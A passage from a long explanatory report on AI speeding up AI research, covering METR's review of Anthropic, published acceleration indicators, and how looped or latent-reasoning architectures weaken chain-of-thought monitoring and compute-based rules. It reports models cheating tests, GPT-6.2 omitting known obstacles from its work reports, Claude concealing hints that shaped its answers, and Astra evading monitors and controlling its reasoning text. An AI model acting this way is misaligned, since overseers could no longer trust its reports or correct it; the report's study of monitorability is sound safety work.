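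Her reading is reasonable at METR's central estimate, but both conditions are open to argument. The first compares the present pace with the *fastest* sustained rate of the past, whereas METR compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's fastest sustained stretch before AI began to help had been 20% quicker than that average, METR's factor of 2 would become 1.7. On the other hand, Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, so it could meet the condition before the doubling arrives if it sees its pace still rising.

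Whether the second condition is met depends on how much of the increase in pace is due to AI, which is disputed. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. With Tadepalli's 44%, the figure is 1.44 times. The wording Cotra gives is unclear on whether AI must account for the full doubling or only most of it, but "plausibly" is a low standard, and a share of 80% would seem to meet it.

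On the same day as its main report, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed a document Anthropic had issued in August. METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, they also found that the public version of the August document "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

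### The redacted evidence and McCandlish's reply

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

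METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Readers can't check this evidence against other sources, so they have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal. They can examine the 1.9 for AECI, at least in outline, but not the evidence for the 80% or the analysis behind the finding that no limit is near.

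Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he thought revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", increasing the danger METR was worried about.

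That is a serious argument, but a new architecture is the kind of discovery that would appear on such a roadmap. If Anthropic's staff or agents had found a much better design during the year, its effect would be included in the 1.9, and readers of the public text could not distinguish it from the effects of better data, better reinforcement learning or faster experiments. Even an outside evaluator who learned of the design might be unable to mention it.

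McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish a report "in the coming weeks" with its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, an account of where it stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security.

### Thirteen months from start to publication

The acceleration began around October 2025, if METR has dated it correctly. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic was already watching for acceleration, but the public could not see the results.

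In its May 2026 review of the same document, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but not the argument for it. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because outside evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research by itself. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially long before fully automating it. METR later estimated that the faster pace had already lasted about seven months.

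Kwa's note followed in July, and Anthropic's public risk report in August. According to Mowshowitz's article of 9 November, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier, in late September. Informed outsiders had expected less; Mowshowitz cites Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

The public therefore waited about 11 months for a first official figure and 13 for an independent one. At 1.9 times the old pace, 13 months bring about as much progress as 25 months did before. METR published its figure 16 weeks after 15 July, when it thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the early warning threshold. It could produce the figure only because Anthropic had invited it in, and the assessment took 11 weeks of the wait.

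## The indicators AI developers publish and how soon they could show a jump

Between visits like METR's to Anthropic, outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish about their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, and Anthropic published an index of its own. OpenAI published a second set of figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. A better architecture might affect these figures indirectly, though neither company designed them to reveal one.

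### Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's main indicator is the share of research tasks that its coding agents complete on their own.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

According to the September post, OpenAI calculates such rates by having an AI system read the records of researchers' sessions with coding agents and judge whether each task succeeded. OpenAI sorts the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. It also drops any point on its graph based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

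Leaving out the uncertain cases can make the published success rate very different from the true one. Suppose 30 of 100 sessions succeed, 35 fail and 35 are unclear. The published rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. OpenAI does not give the share of uncertain cases in either post's main findings.

The rates also differ greatly by kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's November post with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

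| Kind of work | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

The overall rate can therefore rise without any improvement in the agents. If the rate is 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks, and researchers give agents equal numbers of each, the combined rate is 52%. If they switch to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it rises to 68%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The overall rate can also understate improvement, since researchers who trust the agents more may give them harder work.

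Testing a new architecture takes several steps in sequence. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for August to October of 43% for building research infrastructure and 58% for analysis. If an agent had to build the test, launch the run and analyse the result, and each step failed independently, it would complete all three unaided about 9% of the time. The real figure could be higher because an agent can retry a failed step, but a single success rate still overstates how often an agent would complete a whole project. In the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

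In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the same data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do. He finds that from June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's benchmark chart predict. He mostly leaves Anthropic out of the comparison because it has published less detailed data.

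### Usage, and what researchers would give up for it

OpenAI also reports how much its researchers use agents. At the prices it charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. These figures measure inputs to research, so a fourfold rise in spending could produce much less than a fourfold rise in progress.

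OpenAI came closer to measuring the benefit by asking 101 staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute.

These answers imply a modest speed-up. If a team would as soon lose 40% of its people as lose its agents, it values the agents as much as a 1.7-fold rise in labour productivity, since 1/0.6 = 1.67. By Greenblatt's formula for labour and compute, that means 1.32 times as much progress. If the team would as soon lose 30% of its compute as lose its agents, the figure is only 1.17. The questions were hypothetical, and losing colleagues does harm that the formula leaves out. Still, a 1.7-fold gain is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for the company's Mythos model, and close to Greenblatt's own estimate for that model of about 1.6,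 which Todd cites.

### Who had the ideas

OpenAI's interviews with researchers are the published evidence most relevant to architecture, because they covered who came up with the central ideas behind recent models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, while models helped implement those ideas.

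For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the answers changed only among researchers working on pretraining, the main training run. They described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

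Architecture decisions are mostly part of pretraining, so an improvement made by an AI would probably show up first in these interviews. But the interviews rely on a few people's recollections and don't show whether any of the ideas were about architecture. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research its own model does. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to Infobae, no task Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

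Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the research work in the company, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on the tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model may rate similar models' work too highly. A newer rater may also apply the definition of "leads" differently from an older one, in which case part of a rise would come from the change of rater. Asking people outside the company to rate a sample of the same tasks would show how large these errors are.

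Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up a program that trains a small network. The test has an objective score, but it measures one well-defined engineering skill. A model could score well by finding faster code without changing the network, as AlphaEvolve did for Google.

### OpenAI's self-improvement rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High for self-improvement if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if, for several months, it makes a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took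 in 2024.

In July 2026 OpenAI rated none of its GPT-5.6 models High in this category. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR tested Sol, the strongest of them, before release and judged it below Critical.

In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Mowshowitz quotes the passages in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. News outlets correctly reported Astra's rating that month, including EconoTimes in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI calls Astra the first model it is "deploying externally" at this level, which leaves open whether a model used only inside the company reached it earlier.

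Five tests supported the decision:

- finding out why a failed OpenAI experiment went wrong;
- writing a small routine that runs faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip;
- cutting the time it takes to train NanoGPT, a small language model, to a set accuracy;
- improving an already trained model within a fixed budget;
- building models for data-science competitions.

Mowshowitz calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump, and thinks the five tests are good enough only when combined with experience of using the model. Infobae reports a poll closer to the official definition, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model.

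The tests have changed too often to form a trend. The GPT-5.2 system card of December 2025 listed four, and only a revised version of the competition test is among the five used for GPT-6.2. The rating is also coarse because it has only two thresholds, so a model that barely passes High gets the same label as one just short of full automation.

### How long a faster pace takes to stand out

Scores on a capability index provide a more continuous record. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's own estimate.

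A worked example shows how soon such an index could reveal a faster pace. Suppose that:

- the index normally rises by 15 points a year;
- the pace doubles to 30 points a year on a certain day;
- the developer releases a model on that day and every two months afterwards;
- each score differs from the trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points.

An analyst fits a line through the new scores and compares its slope with the old 15. The uncertainty of the slope, its standard error, is

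s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where s is the scatter of 2 points, t is each model's release date in years, and t̄ is the average of those dates. With three models, the dates are 0, 0.167 and 0.333, and the average is 0.167. The squared distances from the average add up to 0.0556, whose square root is 0.236, so the standard error is 2/0.236 = 8.5 points a year. A change of 15 is only 1.8 times that. Statisticians usually want at least twice.

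| Models since the change | Months since the change | Standard error (points a year) | Change divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 17.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The doubling therefore stands out after about six months, or about ten months if the scatter is 4 points instead of 2. An analyst would need 11 models over 20 months to distinguish 16.4 points a year from 14, so OpenAI's slightly higher figure is not yet evidence of acceleration. That figure also comes from a different version of the index and a different period.

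Other measures of ability are noisier. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, a range of almost four doublings (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Buntz reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

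### A single step shows sooner

One better architecture would produce a step in the index rather than a steeper slope, unless it also sped up later research. A step of 5 points is 2.5 times the scatter, so the first model to use the design would stand out. A model exactly on trend would score that far above it by chance 0.6% of the time. With six releases a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 4%.

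Cunningham and colleagues allow 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, so 5 points is a 2.2-fold compute-equivalent gain. The table converts gains from earlier sections the same way, as if a frontier model had improved by the same factor.

| Gain | Factor | Index points | Multiples of the scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-First DeltaNet over Gated DeltaNet-2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
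| ASI-Arch's best design over DeltaNet | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Primer over the improved Transformer | 2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Transformer over earlier networks | 7.2 | 12.8 | 6.4 |

A gain as large as the Transformer's would be obvious in the first model that used it. Most of the gains that searches have found so far would be too small to distinguish from the usual variation between models.

A step also looks like an acceleration for a while. If the analyst fits a line through the last model before a 5-point step and the three models after it, the slope is 9 points a year too steep. With six models after the step, a year's worth, the slope is still 3 points a year too steep.

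The Mythos model shows how hard it is to interpret a real case. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that it represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the index. At 15 points a year, that is about 5 points above trend. He still thought a single model should hardly change anyone's estimate of the trend, and that the most plausible explanations were a fluke or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large.

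### The wait before release

These delays start when a model's scores become public. Before that, a new design needs tests at intermediate sizes, then a full training run, then safety checks. If those take three, three and two months, outsiders see the jump eight months after the discovery. If the design also doubles the pace of later progress, they can confirm that after 14 months. A developer can extend the delay indefinitely by keeping the model for internal use.

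OpenAI's usage and success figures come out faster. Its September post used data up to mid-August, and its November post used data up to October. But OpenAI decides whether and when to publish them.

### What the figures would show if the cause were a secret architecture

| Published figure | Who does the rating | Effect of a secret architecture |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's task success rates | an AI classifier at OpenAI | none until a model with the new design works as an agent, and then an ordinary-looking rise |
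| R&D Automation Index | Anthropic's models | none if people found the design, and a tiny one if Claude did |
| OpenAI's interviews about ideas | the researchers themselves | possibly a credit to Codex, without a description of the idea |
| Self-improvement rating | OpenAI | none unless the new model crosses a threshold |
| Capability index | benchmark scores | a step with no stated cause |

OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If the classifier relies partly on an agent's own account, these omissions would raise the measured success rate.

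Prices are another public clue, since an efficient design can make a model cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. A better architecture could explain this, but so could cheaper chips, a lower profit margin or shorter answers, and OpenAI says the new model uses fewer output tokens.

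### What reporting duties and inspections would add

OpenAI argues in both posts that governments should require AI companies to track and publicly report their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown when the September post came out. OpenAI intends to keep publishing even if the law doesn't require it, while protecting security and proprietary information.

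A reporting duty could set the definitions and publication dates, so that a company couldn't change its tests or skip a bad quarter. It could also cover models that the company hasn't released, which would remove the longest part of the delay.

Training compute would be the most useful figure for developers to add if the aim is to detect a new architecture. A step of 5 points can come from a 2.2-fold gain in efficiency or from 2.2 times as much compute, and outsiders can't tell which unless they know how much compute the developer used. An inspector with access to the company could also ask it to train the old and new designs on the same data at several compute budgets, to measure the compute-equivalent gain and see whether it grows with scale. The inspector could publish the size of the gain without describing the design, but rivals would learn from a published gain of 5 that such a design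 exists. Anthropic would probably count that as part of the roadmap it wants to withhold.

A reporting duty that covered only a company's most capable models could mislead readers about compute. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. The amount it gave to other models rose by 17.2% over the same week, offsetting about 85% of the loss. A report on Astra alone would have made it look as if this research had slowed by more than half, when total computing power had barely changed.

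## What an unfamiliar architecture would do to safety methods and rules

Researchers used Transformers to develop most of today's methods for checking AI systems. A new architecture could weaken those methods even if models built on it were no more dangerous than their predecessors. The clearest case so far is models that reason in rows of numbers instead of written text. Small research models have done this for about two years, and in September 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had built a limited form of it into GPT-6 Astra.

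### Why Transformers write their reasoning down

A Transformer sends each word through a fixed number of layers, probably around 100 in leading models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and each layer can do one step. The model then has to go through its layers about ten times. It writes a token after each pass, and that token is the only way to get a result from the top layer back to the bottom one. Researchers call the resulting text the chain of thought.

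Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that this gives safety researchers an unusual opportunity. A second AI system, the monitor, can read the chain of thought and flag or block a harmful action. Models that cheated in tests have often written something like "Let's hack" first. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify such behavior. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect chains of thought to be monitorable. A Transformer has to write down its reasoning on hard tasks, and it tends to do so on easier ones too. The second reason is weaker, because a model could lose the habit.

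Korbak and colleagues also list ways developers could lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning, among them much more reinforcement learning, training that rewards reasoning for looking good, and new architectures. A network that can carry out a long chain of steps internally might not need to write any of them down. They therefore suggest that developers consider whether to proceed with such a design and, if they release the model, explain the decision in its published safety document. Korbak's coauthors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among them Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

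Even a Transformer's chain of thought can leave out what influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet received hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed its answer, the model mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average.

### Coconut: reasoning without words

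An ordinary language model ends each pass with a row of numbers, the hidden state h. It computes softmax(Wh), where W is a table of trained weights, to get a probability for every token. It picks one token and looks up that token's row of numbers, which becomes the next input. A choice among 50,000 tokens carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(50,000) ≈ 15.6 bits of information, so most of what h contained doesn't reach the next pass directly.

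Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this step. Their method, Coconut, feeds h straight back in as the next input. A marker switches the model into this mode after the question, and another switches it back to text for the answer. To teach it, the researchers replaced written steps with vectors a little at a time. For a problem with three written steps and two vectors per step, the training goes like this:

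| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| Start | step 1, step 2, step 3 |
| 1 | 2 vectors, step 2, step 3 |
| 2 | 4 vectors, step 3 |
| 3 | 6 vectors |

The training loss covers only the remaining text, so the vectors can hold whatever helps the model predict that text, whether or not it summarizes the deleted step.

In one logic puzzle, the model had to work out which made-up category "Alex" belonged to. The researchers forced it back into text after each vector to see which step it rated likeliest. After one vector this was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which lies on a different branch. A written chain that always took the likeliest step would have chosen "lempus", but a vector can represent several options at once.

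| Method, with GPT-2 | School maths | Logic puzzles (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| The stages, with a fixed "pause" token instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |

On the logic puzzles, nearly all the improvement came from training in stages, since a meaningless pause token did almost as well as the vectors. The vectors helped on school maths, but written reasoning still scored 8.8 points higher, though it used about three times as many tokens.

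This kind of design was still small in scale in 2026. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested it on networks of up to 4 billion weights, and *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) went up to 8 billion. According to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), existing methods typically use only around ten vectors. Training is also awkward, because the model has to compute the vectors one after another and learns little without written reasoning to imitate first.

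### Looped layers and GPT-6 Astra

A looped Transformer does its extra work before it writes a token, by running some of its layers several times with the same weights. If F layers run once and R layers run T times, the number of layers in sequence is

F + T × R

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice and so has an effective depth of 44. People built an early version of this design, the Universal Transformer, in 2018. It did worse than the plain Transformer in the tests by Narang and colleagues.

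On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported, citing an anonymous source, that Astra uses looping. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not deny that Astra loops, but said that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the earlier example, a model twice as deep would need five passes instead of ten, so it would still have to write down much of its reasoning.

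OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, nevertheless reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own tests. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

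Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. The news site Forkast gives scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. Six months earlier, OpenAI had presented its models' weakness at this as reassuring in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

### Did looping cause the decline?

Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Raschka agrees about Astra, arguing in Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese version of his article, that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less of its reasoning. OpenAI's small model Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is harder to interpret.

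Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested looping directly. They gave models a cue, such as a user's guess at the answer, and a monitor checked whether the chain of thought admitted relying on it. They scored the result as

score = min(f/r, 1), with r = (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)/p<sub>1</sub>

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>0</sub> are the shares of correct answers with and without the cue, and f is the share of the correct answers given with the cue that are flagged by the monitor. If a model is right 80% of the time with the cue and 40% without it, at least half of its correct answers with the cue are due to the cue, so r = 0.5. If the monitor flags 30% of those correct answers, f = 0.3 and the score is 0.6.

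The researchers used Ouro, a family of small looped models from ByteDance whose loop count users can change after training. The table shows how the version with 1.4 billion weights scored when they told it to conceal the cue.

| Task | 4 loops (the default) | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, more loops made little consistent difference. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor, although the models also differed in training data and recipes. Looping can therefore make models harder to monitor on some tasks, but it doesn't have to. These models are small, so the results are only weak evidence about Astra.

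In a later study of larger models, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, OpenAI reported that some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without a chain of thought. A lower loss in the main training run does too, so any better architecture could have this effect, whether it loops or not. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls this control and the ability to reason without a chain of thought imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it still expects more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor. A month later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its own tests.

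Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about what other developers would do next. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, cites studies in which looped Transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Competitors would find a reduction that large hard to ignore. Once a model can loop, developers can also easily make it loop more. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could greatly increase looping, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*.

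### Which interpretability tools need a Transformer

If a model doesn't write down its reasoning, researchers have to study its internal numbers, and some of their tools for this depend on attention. For example, they can trace where the model got a piece of information by looking at how much weight an attention head (one of the parallel attention operations in a layer) gives to each earlier word. A state-space layer such as Mamba's has no attention weights, because it merges everything it has processed into a fixed-size summary.

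The loss isn't always complete. DeltaNet, the linear attention layer that ASI-Arch started from, stores values v under keys k in a table and corrects the table by a fraction β at each word. Its update is linear, so an analyst can multiply it out and recover the weight that each earlier word i has in the answer to a query q after n words:

weight<sub>i</sub> = β<sub>i</sub> k<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> (I − β<sub>i+1</sub>k<sub>i+1</sub>k<sub>i+1</sub><sup>T</sup>) … (I − β<sub>n</sub>k<sub>n</sub>k<sub>n</sub><sup>T</sup>) q

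I is the table that leaves a row of numbers unchanged when the row is multiplied by it. Suppose two words share a key of length 1, the query equals that key, and β is 0.5. If the words' values are 8 and 10, the table holds 4 after the first word and 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7 after the second. The formula gives the first word a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second a weight of 0.5, which produces the same result, 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. These weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1, so they are harder to interpret than attention shares. If a layer has a more complicated update, it might not be possible to divide its output exactly among the words.

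Other tools need only a hidden state, which almost any network has. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a property, such as deception, from the hidden state. The logit lens applies the model's final step to a hidden state from a middle layer, to show which words the model would predict from that state. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried three tools of this general kind on Mamba and a similar design and found that most of them worked, though the networks were small by 2026 standards.

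This question already arises with hybrid models. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* reports that 48 of the 64 layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B are Gated DeltaNet layers. A tool that follows attention heads would cover only a quarter of that model's layers.

There is also some evidence that researchers can partly decode what models that reason in vectors are computing. When Hao and colleagues decoded Coconut's first vector in a maths problem, it often corresponded to an intermediate result. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes how Ramjee deliberately gave a Coconut-style model hidden bad behaviour, and a probe detected the misaligned reasoning even when the output looked fine. It also describes how Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a form of the logit lens to recover part of the intermediate calculations in two such models.

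But a number that researchers can decode from a vector may not be the one the model uses. To check, they have to change the vector and see whether the answer changes. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a causal study of the same two kinds of model, makes this point in its title. A probe also detects only the property it was trained to find, whereas a readable chain of thought gives whole sentences.

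Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system already in use, in which probes first look for suspicious patterns and other models then read the monitored model's reasoning and actions. Changing the architecture would mean training the probes again, because they fit the hidden states of one particular model.

### Rules that count training compute

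The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. If a new architecture cut the computation needed by a factor of 10, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and fall below the threshold.

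The table shows how this works for gains of different sizes, assuming each gain holds at this scale. The last column assumes 1,000 chips that each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

| Compute-equivalent gain | Operations to match an old 10<sup>25</sup> model | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 10<sup>25</sup> | 116 days |
| 1.7 (ASI-Arch's best design over DeltaNet) | 5.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 68 days |
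| 7.2 (the Transformer over earlier networks) | 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 days |
| 10 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 12 days |

If the gain grew with compute and was only fivefold at the smaller budget, the new model would need 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, still far below the threshold.

Ordinary progress weakens the threshold in the same way. The Act entered into force in August 2024. If efficiency has tripled every year since then, it had risen about 13-fold by December 2026, more than the tenfold gain in this example. A new architecture would add two years of progress at once, and the regulator might not know. The largest developers would probably stay above the threshold anyway, because they would use the saved compute to train a more capable model. The models that fell below it would mostly come from smaller companies that had adopted the design.

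Under the Act, the European Commission can change the threshold to reflect better algorithms, and it can classify a model as a systemic risk even if the model is below the threshold. But it would have to find out about the gain in time to do either. Company thresholds based on capability or the speed of research, such as Anthropic's, don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on how many operations the training took.

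Looped models add a smaller problem. After training, a user can double the number of loops Ouro runs, which roughly doubles the computation for each token without adding to the training total. Wang and colleagues found that the extra loops mostly left Ouro's accuracy unchanged, so they aren't yet a useful way to avoid the rule. They would be if a later model got much better with more loops.

Rules about oversight could fail in a similar way. A rule requiring companies to monitor a model's chain of thought would achieve little if the model wrote down only a small part of its reasoning. A rule requiring companies to show that their monitors catch a given share of planted violations would work for any architecture. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026), a legal article, argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of scrutiny. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher,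 has called for an industry standard on monitorability with "thoughtful technical specifications".

### How easily a design spreads

Governments can count chips and stop them at a border, but a network design can be a few pages of text or less. Primer's squared ReLU and the formula for attention each take one line to describe, so a departing employee can remember such an idea.

Astra is some evidence of how quickly this can happen. The technique's name reached the press two days before the release, although OpenAI had published nothing about the architecture. Papers on looping were already available, and competitors could now learn from the press that a leading developer apparently thought it worth using. Mynet, citing other outlets, says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also discussing the technique. Competitors would also need the number of loops, the layers involved and the training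 recipe, which the leak did not include.

An idea can be of little use without such details, as a test by Digisensus, a small company in Vilnius, shows. The company looped the middle layers of two finished open models without retraining them. Across 34 configurations of one model and dozens of the other, no setting raised accuracy by more than the noise. A published recipe had reported gains of up to 2.6 points on smaller models, so the trick may work less well on larger ones. A competitor that trained a looped model from the start could do better.

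Kahn notes that hiding part of a model's reasoning makes it harder for others to train a copy on its output. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make their models less readable, even if the new design is no better.

### Could a new design make models safer?

A search could look for transparency as well as performance. The easiest way would be to limit F + T × R, the number of layers a model can use between one token and the next. A program can compute this number from the design without training anything, and reject designs above the limit. TuNAS did something similar with the time a network takes to run on a phone. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 suggests that OpenAI also thinks of depth as a limit, although its own study found that depth isn't the only influence on transparency.

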